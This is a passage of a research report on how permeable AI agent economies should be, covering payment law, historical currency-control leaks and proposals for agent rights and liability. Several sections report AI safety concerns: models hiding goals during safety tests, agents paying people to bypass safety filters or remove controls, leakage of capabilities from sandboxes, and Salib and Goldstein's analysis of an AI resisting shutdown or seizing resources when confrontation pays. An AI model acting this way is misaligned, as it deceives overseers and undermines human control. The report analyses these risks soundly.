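EBA's *Guidelines on the limited network exclusion under PSD2* (2022) explains how national authorities should apply these conditions. (The EBA is the EU's banking regulator, and PSD2 is the EU's payment services directive.) Authorities should ignore whether people can redeem the money, so an agent credit that converts into euros could qualify for the exclusion if agents could spend it only within a small network. A credit that nobody can redeem could still fail to qualify if agents could spend it almost anywhere.

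A limited network needs a common brand and a direct contract between the issuer and every seller, and the issuer must state the maximum number of sellers. If the issuer relies instead on a limited range of goods, those goods must share a common purpose. "Computing for AI agents" might qualify, but a market where agents sell translations, hotel bookings and legal advice probably would not. The exemption for an issuer's own premises covers only physical premises, so an online computing provider couldn't rely on it.

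The EBA also requires technical restrictions on where people can spend the money. Some firms replied that contracts or checks by cashiers should be enough and that changing their payment terminals would be too expensive. The EBA kept the requirement because contracts alone would not stop people from using the money elsewhere. An agent market could meet this requirement fairly easily, since its software could refuse payments to unapproved sellers.

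An issuer must notify the authorities once payments in one EU country exceed €1 million within 12 months. If 1,000 agents there each spend €10 a day, they reach that total in 100 days, and the issuer must report then rather than at the end of the year. Splitting the market into several specialised currencies, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, would not avoid the threshold if one company issued them all, because the company must add their payments together.

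People who use an exempt currency don't have the rights that EU law gives users of ordinary payment services, so a legally closed agent economy may be riskier for its users.

### Value without redemption

In Big Fish Casino, a mobile app, people play slot machines and card games with virtual chips. Cheryl Kater bought more than $1,000 worth of chips and lost them. She sued the app's owner, Churchill Downs, under a Washington state law that lets people recover losses from illegal gambling. Under the app's terms of use, the chips had no monetary value and players could not exchange them for cash.

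In *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (Smith, 2018), a federal appeals court held that the chips were nevertheless a "thing of value". Washington state law defines that term to include a credit that lets someone keep playing without charge, and players who ran out of chips had to buy more to continue. The chips were therefore valuable for their use inside the app.

Kater also argued that the chips had value because players sold them on a black market. The app let players transfer chips to one another, and she alleged that Churchill Downs charged a fee for each transfer. The court rejected the black-market argument because the app's terms banned such sales. The EBA, by contrast, does not accept a contractual ban alone as proof that a currency stays within its network.

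Fenwick's *In-Game Currency Triggers State Gambling Laws* notes that the decision only allowed Kater's case to proceed. The court had not considered, for example, whether players' free chips made a difference. According to Bloomberg Law's *Virtual Casino Chips Have Real Value Under Gambling Law* (2018), another appeals court and three district courts had reached the opposite conclusion about other games, though Smith pointed out that different state laws applied. Most trade between agents is not gambling, so few agent credits would raise the same issue. But an operator can't assume that a "no cash value" clause makes its credits worthless in every area of law.

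### Laws for stablecoins and other tokens

The newest statutes cover the kind of money that agents already use over x402. The GENIUS Act, the 2025 US stablecoin law, applies to payment tokens that issuers must redeem for a fixed amount of money. A coin like the proposed ClawCoin might fall outside the Act because its redemption value would follow the cost of computing.

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) is broader. It covers most transferable tokens on a blockchain or similar ledger, even if nobody promises to redeem them. It also has its own limited-network exemption.

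These laws may make agent economies more permeable by giving businesses a lawful way to use convertible money. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June 2026 discussion in which participants said MiCA and the electronic-money rules had given European institutions a legal basis for working with stablecoins. They also described the GENIUS Act as a deliberate attempt to strengthen the dollar's position in digital payments.

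### Classifying four agent credits

The table applies these rules to four invented credits. The rules are mostly settled, but applying them to agents requires inference in every case.

| Credit | United States | European Union | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys computing from one provider and cannot be transferred | Probably not convertible | Not electronic money, because only the issuer accepts it | Fairly certain in the EU, less so in the US |
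| Agents of several firms can transfer it | Operator is a money transmitter if the credit is convertible, which is likely | Exempt only if the network or range of services is limited | The transfer rule is settled, but the credit's status is inference |
| Issuer redeems it for dollars | Convertible, so the issuer is generally a money transmitter | Could still be exempt in a limited network, but otherwise probably regulated | Mostly settled in the US, partly inference in the EU |
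| Issuer refuses to redeem it, but people trade it on an outside market | Probably convertible | Exemption at risk if agents can spend it outside the network | Mostly inference |

The first credit is a borderline case in the US because it has a dollar price. If it counted as convertible, even selling it could make the provider a money transmitter. But it works more like a prepaid bill than a currency, because nobody can use it to pay anyone else.

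The fourth credit is the hardest to classify. Its market price looks like an equivalent value in ordinary money, which would make it convertible under FinCEN's definition. The company running the outside market would probably be an exchanger. The operator could argue that its terms ban the trade. That argument worked in *Kater*, but *Kater* was a gambling case and does not bind FinCEN. If the credit were a blockchain token that owners could move to an outside wallet, it would also lose the US exemption from tax reporting. In the EU, MiCA would probably apply to it.

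### Who must be identified

An agent can hold the password or cryptographic key to a wallet, but it is not a legal person, so according to Clifford Chance it can't own the money, sign a contract or be liable for a debt. FinCEN similarly defines a person as an individual, a company or another body with legal personality. The person to identify is therefore whoever owns or controls the agent.

Who must carry out identity checks depends on how the agent gets its money. An owner who puts credits in her own wallet and lets an agent spend them on services is a user in FinCEN's terms and does not have to register. The exchange that sold her the credits has the legal duties.

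Suppose instead that a company takes $20 from each of 10,000 customers, keeps all their credits in one account and lets their agents spend them. This resembles an arrangement that FinCEN classed as money transmission, in which an exchanger holds currency for its customers and pays third parties on their instructions. The company would probably have to register and keep customer records. It might avoid this by arguing that the payments are part of another service it sells, but that exemption does not apply if moving money is the only service.

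Participants in the 2026 roundtable took a similar view of British law. They said that choosing a product for someone is not usually a regulated activity but starting a payment is, so the operator of an agent that starts payments must be regulated or work through a regulated firm. They also said there was no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an agent that is not a legal person.

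Identification is harder when someone can create millions of wallets in seconds and an agent may exist for only one job. Under one proposal, the owner signs a digital credential that the agent presents whenever it pays. This links the payment to a person without giving the agent a legal identity. The technology exists but is not yet widely used. Some participants thought agent identity was a distraction, because the law already deals with automated trading and other software that acts for people.

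Two agents could also pay each other from wallets that belong to no legal person. The blockchain would record the payment but the law would not recognise it, so the blockchain record could conflict with the legal position in a dispute. This is a serious obstacle to an economy in which agents own their earnings.

Britain's Treasury has indicated that new payment rules will cover agents, and participants also expected guidance from the FCA. They worried that if regulators had power over only financial firms, those firms would bear most of the costs while the companies behind the payment technology stayed unregulated.

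### The incentive to deny convertibility

These rules give operators a reason to keep their currencies closed, which may be what regulators want, but also a reason to call a currency closed while benefiting from outside trade.

Suppose an operator charges 1% on $100 million of payments a year. If people can sell their credits outside, payments rise to $150 million and the operator earns an extra $500,000. If the operator admits that the currency is convertible, meeting its legal duties would cost $800,000 a year. Building technical barriers against outside sales would cost $200,000.

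| Operator's choice | Extra fees | Extra cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the currency is convertible | $500,000 | $800,000 | −$300,000 |
| Ban outside sales and enforce the ban | 0 | $200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Ban outside sales only in the terms of use | $500,000 | 0 | +$500,000 |

The third choice is the most profitable unless the expected penalty exceeds $700,000. If the operator had a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $7 million. These figures are invented, but Kater alleged a similar arrangement, in which the operator banned the sale of chips but charged a fee on the transfers that made sales possible.

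Operators have less incentive to falsely deny that their money is convertible where its legal status depends on more than the written terms. A written ban alone does not secure the European exemption and probably would not secure the American exemption from tax reporting. FinCEN's broad definition may also reduce the benefit of a false denial, but it is vague enough that an honest operator can't be sure when its duties begin and might ban all transfers between agents to be safe.

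European regulators also check whether an exempt network is growing. The issuer must tell the authorities how many payment instruments it plans to issue and the value of the payments it expects, and must notify them again if it plans to add more sellers than it declared. When firms complained that such limits could hold back their growth, the EBA replied that it wanted to prevent networks from growing exponentially without proper oversight. Such checks would suit an agent economy, where the potential damage also depends on size. But the authorities would rely heavily on the operator's own figures, which may not reveal outside sales that look like ordinary payments between agents.

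## Why do boundaries leak as the value behind them grows?

Boundaries tend to leak as the value behind them grows because a way around them often costs about the same to set up however much money people move through it, so larger sums make it more worthwhile. But growth doesn't make a large leak inevitable. The Soviet Union kept its firms' money largely separate from household cash for more than 50 years, and the separation broke down only after the government loosened the rules.

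### The leakage problem

Any route through which an agent economy does something useful outside can also carry harm. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem in *Distributional AGI Safety*. For example, an agent that can order parts from a supplier can also overpay the supplier to get stolen credits out, or hide instructions for another AI system in the order. They are particularly concerned that dangerous capabilities could escape from the sandbox, or that one leak could start a catastrophic chain of failures.

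Operators can make an agent economy more useful by adding routes to the outside, but each one adds risk. If every route has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others, ten routes have almost a 10% chance of at least one leak and 100 routes have a 63% chance. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with narrow uses that are easy to control. But success in a small trial wouldn't show that the boundary would hold once people had much more to gain from getting round it.

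### When a bypass pays for itself

A bypass is a way of moving value across a boundary that avoids its controls. In a simple model, which is this report's own, a bypass is worth building if:

*g* × *V* > *C* + *P*

Here *g* is the price gap between the two sides, *V* is the total value that will go through the bypass, *C* is the cost of setting it up, and *P* is the expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught).

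Suppose credits sell for 10% more outside the sandbox than inside, and a bypass costs $50,000. Without penalties, someone who moves $10,000 a month gains $1,000 and needs 50 months to recover the cost. Someone who moves $10 million a month gains $1 million and recovers the cost in about a day and a half. If the operator closes the bypass after a month, the small user has lost $49,000 and the large one has made $950,000. Closing a bypass can take longer than that. Chile's government took months to close the yen loophole in its capital controls.

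A penalty deters large users only if it grows with the amount moved. The table shows how long the same bypass takes to pay for itself.

| Moved each month | No penalty | Expected penalty of $5,000 a month | Expected penalty of 8% of the amount moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50 months | Never | 250 months |
| $100,000 | 5 months | 10 months | 25 months |
| $10 million | 1.5 days | 1.5 days | 8 days |

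If the expected penalty reached 10% of the amount moved, the bypass would not be profitable at any volume. An operator could achieve this by reliably checking a random tenth of all payments and confiscating the illicit ones it found. The number of checks would grow in proportion to the number of payments, but a fee on each payment could cover the cost, since the fee income would grow too.

The gap is fixed in the model, but a widely used bypass would usually narrow it, because people would buy on the cheap side and sell on the expensive one. Stricter controls can also widen a gap or create one. For example, a conversion cap can lead impatient holders to sell their credits for 80 cents each.

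Four kinds of pressure can make a bypass more attractive. Insiders with access to both sides can set one up easily. Outsiders who want what is behind the boundary widen the gap between the two sides and increase the volume of traffic. Operators who would profit from a more open boundary have less reason to punish people who bypass it. Finally, an exception to the rules can let people through with almost no effort and no penalty, so a route meant for a few may end up carrying most of the traffic.

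### The Soviet Union's two kinds of money

After the credit reforms of 1930–32, Soviet firms paid one another through accounts at the state bank, while households used cash. Money in a firm's account was less useful than cash because the firm could spend it only on purchases the economic plan allowed.

*Money in the Soviet Administrative Command Economy* (Nakamura, 2010) explains how the state kept firms' bank money separate from cash. Each firm had to use a single branch of the state bank, so the branch could monitor all the firm's payments. Firms could withdraw cash only for wages, and the state strictly controlled their wage bills. The state also banned firms from giving one another credit, though unpaid bills between them still financed 13–24% of their liquid assets.

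Nakamura's statistical analysis found that the Soviet separation between account money and cash was effective. Sutela, in *Monetary System, Soviet*, agrees that planners largely maintained it until the reforms of the late 1980s. But Nakamura's analysis left out illegal transactions, and firms had some ways of turning account money into cash throughout the Soviet period.

By then there was much more money behind the boundary. The government was running large budget deficits, and the money supply was growing faster. According to the IMF, World Bank, OECD and EBRD's *The Economy of the USSR* (1990), much of the new money at first stayed in accounts that firms couldn't use freely. Reforms in 1987 and 1988 then gave firms more control over wages and bonuses. The government tried to tax excessive pay rises, but exemptions and weak enforcement undermined the tax.

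The USSR Supreme Soviet's *Law on Cooperatives* (1988) opened another route by letting cooperatives, which were in effect private businesses, expand across production, trade and services. Banks could give them cash only for wages and farm products. But cooperatives did much of their work for state firms, so they could receive money by bank transfer and pay it to their members in cash.

Some cooperatives also found a way to get cash for other purposes. *Crime and the Cooperative Movement*, a chapter from a book about the cooperatives, describes how cooperatives in Tula and Kalinin bought government lottery bonds by bank transfer and sold them for cash at a different bank. In Moscow, people could illegally buy a ready-made cooperative with a bank account, an office and a charter for 100,000 rubles. If cash was worth 10% more than account money, the buyer would recover that price after converting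 1 million rubles.

Insiders made the leak worse. Managers at Moscow's Yava cigarette factory conspired with trade and transport officials to keep tobacco out of state shops and sell it through their own cooperatives. In October 1989 the Supreme Soviet barred managers from joining cooperatives where they had a clear conflict of interest, but officials then used their state jobs to extract bribes from cooperatives. According to *Official Responses*, another chapter of the same book, the rules also changed so often that it was hard to tell what the state wanted, and some local officials ignored or contradicted the central government.

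Sutela writes that the conversion of account money into cash contributed to the collapse of the Soviet system. It was far from the only cause. World oil prices had fallen, the budget deficit reached 11% of GDP in 1988, and state firms could raise wages without using a cooperative. The timing also makes it hard to tell how much of the leak came from the growing amount of money and how much from the new rules.

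### China's foreign exchange certificates

In April 1980 China introduced foreign exchange certificates, a special currency for foreign visitors, who were not allowed to use ordinary yuan. The certificates had the same face value as yuan, but they could buy scarce imported goods in special shops (Liu, 2008, *Changing times*). Visitors could also change up to half the original amount back into foreign money, according to the Hong Kong Department's *Relations between Hong Kong and China* (1993), a British government file.

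These privileges made the certificates worth more than ordinary yuan. Liu reports that in 1993 illegal street traders usually paid 130 yuan for 100 yuan in certificates. They could exchange the certificates for dollars at the official rate of about 5.8 yuan and sell the dollars to local people for about 9. At those rates, a trader paid 754 ordinary yuan for 580 yuan in certificates, exchanged them for $100, and sold the dollars for 900 yuan. The difference of 146 yuan, or 19% of what the trader had paid, had to cover expenses, the risk of prison and any profit.

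Demand came mainly from people the system excluded. Chinese students who wanted to go abroad had to pay for their English tests in foreign currency, but individuals had no official way to buy it. Insiders helped meet this demand. Ding (1998), in *China's Foreign Exchange Black Market and Exchange Flight*, found that embassy staff had regular contacts in the black market and could increase their monthly pay by 50% at the market's peak. State-owned and private firms supplied a larger share, partly by using false invoices to keep foreign earnings abroad. Ding also reports that some regions punished illegal traders severely while others tolerated them, so a trader could reduce the expected penalty by choosing where to work. This evidence is rough because some of it comes from a sample of street traders in Shanghai, and it covers foreign currency in general as well as the certificates.

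The black market existed before the certificates. When China announced them, Hong Kong dollars were already selling for twice the official rate in neighbouring Guangdong province, according to *China attempts tighter controls*, a news report from the time. The Bank of China's *Foreign Exchange Certificates Issued under Improved Forex Administration* says the certificates worked as well as expected, despite the illegal trade and southern shops that showed three prices for the same item. The bank issued the certificates, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the 30% premium partly supports its view, because the premium would have disappeared if people could have freely swapped yuan for certificates.

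In November 1985 China opened its first swap centre, where the government allowed firms to trade foreign currency at a rate closer to the market's than the official rate. Shortly before China merged the two rates in January 1994, only about 20% of foreign-currency transactions took place at the official rate. Most of the rest presumably went through the swap centres, though some would have been illegal.

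China stopped issuing certificates at the same time and withdrew them a year later. People still wanted foreign money, so the street traders stayed in business and began asking for dollars instead. Their trade declined after China let individuals buy foreign money legally, with a limit that rose from $2,000 per trip in 1998 to $50,000 a year in 2007.

### How dollar deposits moved to London

A US rule called Regulation Q capped the interest that American banks could pay on deposits. It didn't apply to dollars deposited outside the United States, which became known as eurodollars. Schenk's *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London* traces the London market to Midland Bank in 1955.

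*Bretton Woods and the Growth of the Eurodollar Market* (Restrepo-Echavarría and Grittayaphong, 2022) shows how Midland obtained pounds for less than the Bank of England's main rate of 4.5%. The bank offered 1.875% on 30-day dollar deposits, more than American banks could pay. It then sold the dollars for pounds and arranged to buy them back later, at an extra cost of 2.125%. The pounds therefore cost Midland 4% in total.

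Controls in Britain and the United States then pushed more business into the eurodollar market. In 1957 Britain restricted lending in pounds to foreigners, so London banks lent them dollars instead. During the 1960s the US government tried to limit the outflow of dollars, but banks and multinational companies found ways around its controls. The eurodollar market grew from $75 billion in 1964 to $264 billion in 1969, in 2020 dollars.

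The banks that ran this bypass profited from it, and the American authorities had little power over the foreign ones. The American banker Walter Wriston recalls in *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital* (2007) that the Bank of England left eurodollars alone even when Britain imposed controls on the pound. Schenk considers the regulatory environment London's main competitive advantage. Italian banks likewise gathered dollars because foreigners' foreign-currency deposits were exempt from Italy's reserve requirements, according to *Banking and Eurodollars in Italy in the 1950s* (2022). Some of the demand came from Soviet-owned banks in London and Paris, which reportedly placed the first eurodollar deposits, according to *Unintentionally Co-creating the International Financial System*.

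American banks used the bypass too. When the cap prevented them from attracting deposits at home, they could raise dollars through their foreign branches (Carlson and Wheelock, 2016, *Near-Money Premiums, Monetary Policy, and the Integration of Money Markets*). In October 1969 the Federal Reserve began requiring banks to hold reserves against what they owed those branches, which made the bypass more expensive but did not close it.

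The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on large short-term deposits in 1970 and on large longer-term ones in 1973. The eurodollar market was one reason. Another was the 1970 bankruptcy of the railway company Penn Central, which cut other companies off from a source of short-term loans, so banks needed money to lend to them. Opening the boundary had mixed effects on the Federal Reserve's control over the economy. Carlson and Wheelock found that by the mid-1970s it had to buy or sell more securities to move its main interest rate, but changes in that rate had more effect on other rates.

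### Boundaries that held

The interest cap on small savings lasted into the 1980s. For much of the mid-1970s, about 90% of US banks paid small savers at or near the legal maximum, according to an estimate that Carlson and Wheelock cite. Banks would probably have had to pay more if those savers could easily have moved their money elsewhere.

The bypass model suggests why small savers stayed. If a London bank paid one percentage point more, moving $1 million there for a month would earn an extra $833, but moving $1,000 would earn only 83 cents. Small savers had a lot of money in total, but each had little to gain by moving their share. A boundary can therefore hold around a large sum if the money is split into small amounts among many people who can't share a bypass.

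The Soviet separation is a stronger counterexample because the boundary held for large firms while the economy grew. Officially, output rose by almost 8% a year in the late 1960s, though the true figure was probably lower. The state owned the only bank that handled firms' payments, controlled their main source of cash, and could punish their managers. But this control meant that firms needed permission for almost everything they bought. An agent economy run the same way would lose most of the benefits of a market.

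Feeding America's food-bank currency has stayed closed since 2005 with much milder controls. All its users are known charities that expect to keep trading with one another, and few outsiders would want the right to bid for truckloads of donated food.

Across these cases, exceptions look like the most dangerous of the four pressures. The largest leaks went through openings that governments had created or tolerated: cooperatives, swap centres and foreign branches. The comparison may exaggerate the importance of exceptions because legal transactions leave better records than illegal ones. The sample is also small and was chosen from boundaries known to have leaked. Even so, an operator that makes an exception, such as one for hospital agents, should limit how much money can pass through it. Otherwise, other owners will have a reason to register their agents as hospital agents.

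### What AI agents change

AI agents could make a bypass cheaper to find and much cheaper to copy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may learn to exploit small price differences faster than people can react. If one agent spends $50,000 developing a bypass and others can copy it for $100, an owner who gains $1,000 a month by moving $10,000 through it would recover the cost of a copy in three days, compared with 50 months for the original.

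Few people would open a foreign account to earn an extra 83 cents, but an agent might do it without being asked if the work cost less than a cent. This would remove the protection that kept small savers' money in American banks, so an operator couldn't assume that small users would ignore a small gap.

Monitoring would become cheaper as well. The Soviet lottery-bond scheme involved two banks, and neither would have seen anything unusual from its own half alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a permanent record of all transactions, which software could search for money moving in circles or supposedly independent agents working together. If each check cost a hundredth of a cent, an operator could check 10 million payments a month for $1,000. Enforcement could then keep up with the volume of payments, at least inside the market.

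But software can't check payments it has no record of, such as a bank transfer for credits or the dollars RuneScape players paid for in-game gold. Even complete records can be hard to interpret. For example, estimates of independent trade over x402 differ widely.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on interactions between agents, partly to discourage them from probing the market for weaknesses. At one cent per attempt, trying 100,000 bypasses would cost only $1,000. That might stop an agent from searching for a small gain, but not for a large one. Honest agents would pay the tax too.

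A deposit that agents lose if they break the rules could be a stronger deterrent, but it would have to grow with the amount they can move. Suppose an agent has deposited $10,000 and the operator detects one bypass in five. The expected penalty is $2,000, which would deter an agent that could gain $1,000 but not one that could gain $1 million. To deter the second agent, the deposit would have to be more than $5 million, which few honest owners could afford. The operator could instead limit how much an agent with a $10,000 deposit can move before someone reviews its payments.

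There is little direct evidence on whether AI would help people find bypasses more than it would help operators detect them. But even before operators find a bypass, they can watch for a widening gap between the outside price of credits and the official price. A wider gap makes bypasses more profitable, so operators can respond by adding checks or reducing the gap before more people start using one.

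## How permeable should the boundary be?

The best arguments so far favour opening the boundary gradually, starting with work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. But some researchers want AI agents to own money and trade on equal terms with people, while others fear that an economy that needs people less will stop serving them. Nobody has tested any of these positions in a large agent economy.

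### Opening by stages

Tomašev and colleagues want firms, academics and regulators to run small agent economies together before anyone builds a large one. In one such pilot, agents might manage a city's delivery vehicles. The organisers would expand each pilot gradually, and only with the support of everyone involved. In risky sectors, agents might first have to pass a trial in a closed market. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that people may always need to make the decisions in some fields.

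The main argument for this order is that it is easier to open a market later than to close it. If agents in a closed trial send imaginary vans to the wrong place, they waste only computing time. But once shops have sold their own vans and rely on the agents, a regulator who closed the market would leave them without deliveries.

However, a closed trial may not predict what happens in an open market, because outsiders can't profit from tricking the agents and the agents' owners have no money at stake. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also cites evidence that AI models may hide their goals during safety tests. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues) concedes that full insulation "limits economic realism".

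Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, are more optimistic about laboratory tests. They point out that researchers can give AI agents stakes that mirror real ones and repeat an experiment cheaply, which is difficult with human subjects. Such tests may reproduce the agents' own incentives, but they leave out dishonest owners and thieves trying to break in.

Small trials can also miss rare failures. If agents complete 300 independent jobs without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate 300 successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. An open market with 10,000 such jobs a day could then have 100 serious failures daily. After 3,000 successful jobs, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 0.1%. This is a good reason to expand in steps, if later jobs resemble earlier ones.

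### Agents as independent owners

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) argues that agents should be "economic peers" of humans. An agent could create its own identity and wallet on an open blockchain, without a bank or a human sponsor. It would use its earnings to pay for computing and electricity, and could hire other agents.

Xu's practical argument is that agents will make too many small payments for people to handle. No person could approve millions of purchases a day at a tenth of a cent each, and a card fee of 30 cents would be 300 times the price. But agents already make tiny payments over x402 with money that people supply. Xu's argument supports letting agents pay without a person approving each purchase, but it doesn't show that agents need to own the money.

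Xu acknowledges that ownership also creates a new danger. An agent with its own money could pay people to do what its safety filters prevent it from doing, or bribe them to remove its controls. Xu suggests banning some agents from hiring people, requiring several approvals for large payments, and keeping critical infrastructure under human authority with emergency shutdown switches. These restrictions would make agents much less independent than the word "peers" implies.

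Salib and Goldstein have a different reason for giving AI systems property. They are concerned with future systems at least as capable as people that pursue their own goals. Under present law, an AI company can shut down or retrain a system whose goals it dislikes. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

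Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People might then trade computing power for a new medicine. Both sides would gain from each trade, and the prospect of many more would give them a reason to keep the peace. The threat of a fine could also deter an AI that had property to lose. They argue that an agreement not to attack wouldn't help, because after a breach there might be nobody left to enforce it. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, since people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful.

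Suppose an AI could seize resources worth 100 now or earn 10 a year by trading with people. At an interest rate of 5%, trading forever is worth 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200, so the AI does better by trading. But if it expects to need people for only five more years, trading is worth about 43, and it does better by seizing the resources now. The rights protect people only while the AI expects future trade to be worth more than what it could seize.

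Salib and Goldstein reply that people could stay useful even if AI became better at everything. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing them would cost her $500 in legal fees, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its computing time for something more valuable.

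They admit that this argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy too. The AI would then have a strong incentive to take over power production. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also finds no stable peaceful outcome in its model if confrontation is at least as attractive to the AI as cooperation. Property rights would have to make cooperation more attractive than confrontation to keep the peace.

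### Control and liability

Some property rights for AI systems would make a dangerous system harder to stop. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems an inalienable right to own their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the computing power they need to exist. Taken literally, this right could prevent a court from ordering a shutdown.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights needn't be absolute. Human rights often conflict, and courts resolve those conflicts through fair procedures, so courts could do the same for AI. But a court may take months to decide, and an agent can move money in seconds, so an operator would probably need the power to suspend an agent immediately and justify it afterwards.

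Victims also need someone to pay them. Hadfield and Koh describe two options. The first is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. But few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an instruction such as "go make $1 million" could lead an agent to do almost anything. The second is to make the agent a legal person that victims can sue, which works only if it has assets that a court can seize. If it has $50,000 and causes $2 million of damage, its victims can recover at most 2.5% of their losses.

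Xu would start by holding the agent's human sponsor responsible and gradually rely more on insurance and deposits. Insurance could cover the missing $1.95 million in this example, but insurers would have little past data for setting premiums, and a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable body, like a company. That would help when no single agent caused the harm, but a court would still have to decide which agents belonged to the group and where to find the money.

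Hadfield and Koh also consider what should go on an agent's record. A permanent record of broken contracts would discourage cheating, but it might exclude an agent forever because of one accident. They think agents may need licences for work such as law, finance or managing critical infrastructure. Licensing would open the boundary by sector, with a separate test for each kind of work.

### Limiting each agent instead of the market

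In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes basing each agent's economic permissions on its test results. The tests measure whether the agent obeys its constraints, whether it resists false information, and whether ethical reasons change its behaviour. A more capable agent doesn't get broader permissions unless it also does better on these tests.

Each score allows the agent to reach a certain level, and its overall level is the lowest of the three. Suppose levels 1 to 4 require scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the same thresholds apply to every test:

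| Test | Agent's score | Highest level allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying constraints | 0.92 | 4 |
| Resisting false information | 0.55 | 2 |
| Acting on ethical reasons | 0.85 | 3 |

The agent gets level 2. If the limits are $1,000 at level 2 and $10,000 at level 3, it may take on contracts with total penalties of up to $1,000. Its average score of 0.77 would have put it at level 3, but under the weakest-link rule, an agent can't make up for being easy to deceive by being good at following instructions.

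The scores also decline until the agent takes the tests again. If they fall by 2% a month, 0.55 drops below 0.5 after five months and the agent moves down to level 1. Random checks can demote it sooner. An agent that delegates a job remains liable for it, and every agent in the chain must have the level the job requires.

This would let an operator restrict a careless agent without closing the whole market. But Baxi's claim that ability and robustness are unrelated rests on limited evidence. In one earlier test of nine models, the correlation between a model's size and its resistance to false information was 0.08. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 0.7.

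Baxi also claims to prove that the economy's overall safety can't fall as it grows, but the proof is wrong. Baxi measures overall safety as the average of the agents' weakest scores, weighted by the penalties in their contracts. Suppose a market has one agent with a weakest score of 0.9 and $10,000 in penalties. If a second agent joins with a weakest score of 0.5 and $1,000 in penalties, the average falls from 0.90 to 0.86. The proof shows only that a new agent adds a positive amount to the total, and the average can still fall when that happens.

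The limit on each agent is more useful, but it caps contract penalties, not the harm an agent can do. An agent with a $1,000 penalty could still cause $1 million of damage. The scheme also covers only jobs that a computer can check, and Baxi acknowledges that it needs testing in simulations or pilots. Established firms might push for high thresholds to exclude rivals, while agents with votes might lower them.

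### Open standards and commercial walls

Tomašev and colleagues recommend open standards so that agents from different companies can find, negotiate with and pay one another. They worry that agents will otherwise end up in "walled gardens", able to deal only with others on the same platform. Such a boundary may protect the platform's profits more than the public.

Suppose a platform takes 15% of a $200 translation fee. If the buyer's agent could reach the translator directly, the buyer and translator could share the $30. A platform that also supplies the buyer's agent could favour its own translation service, and the buyer might never see a better offer.

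The owner of a closed platform can check sellers, remove fraudulent agents and refund customers after a mistake. Keeping platforms separate may also stop problems from spreading from one to another, as dividing agents into separate groups can. A regulator could distinguish safety rules from commercial ones by asking whether the platform's own agents must also follow them, and whether rival agents that comply are allowed in.

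Two markets can communicate openly without letting money move freely between them. They could use the same format for offers and receipts but limit how many credits can pass from one to the other. Customers could then compare prices across both markets, and neither market would be fully exposed to a crash in the other.

### Could separation make people less important?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay for labour is about 60%. A firm that wants customers has to offer things people want, and workers can strike or quit. If AI agents do most of the work and buying, people lose much of this influence even if no agent tries to take power.

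People could lose influence without becoming poorer. Suppose they spend $70 billion a year and agents spend $30 billion. If agents' spending rises to $630 billion while people's stays the same, people's share of spending falls from 70% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

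An agent economy that needed little from outside would be particularly worrying. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that if machines could sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity would lose its "trade leverage" over them. A boundary that kept people from earning agent currency could have a similar effect, even if its designers meant to protect them from a financial crash.

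But opening the boundary wouldn't necessarily preserve human influence. Tomašev and colleagues call the displacement of human jobs perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable sandbox. In a more closed economy, people could keep control by issuing the currency, deciding what agents earn it for, and owning the computers. Who controls these things may matter more than how easily money crosses the boundary.

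The forecast of gradual disempowerment is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. If disempowerment damaged the institutions that build power stations and chip factories, AI progress might slow. This could delay further disempowerment, but people could still lose a lot of influence before progress slowed.

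### Buying electricity for a city

Suppose power stations can supply 1,000 megawatt-hours during one hour of a heatwave. The city's homes, hospitals and shops need 800, and agents for data centres that run AI agents bid for 400. The city's buying agent can pay up to $300 per megawatt-hour, while the data centres' agents can pay $400. In an ordinary auction, the data centres get all 400 and the city gets 600, which leaves it 200 short.

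Xu proposes that agents negotiate electricity prices directly with producers while smart meters record consumption. The other entries apply each approach to the example.

| Approach | Rules for buying power | Who goes short |
|---|---|---|
| Opening by stages | Agents practise on a simulated grid and then a campus before they buy for a city | Depends on the priorities people set before opening |
| Agents as independent owners | Agents buy directly from producers, but people can intervene | The city, unless someone intervenes |
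| Limits for each agent | Only agents with high enough test scores can bid | The city, if both sides' agents qualify |
| Open standards | Approved agents can reach any producer | The city, unless another producer has spare power |
| Protecting human influence | The city reserves power for people before agents bid | The data centres |

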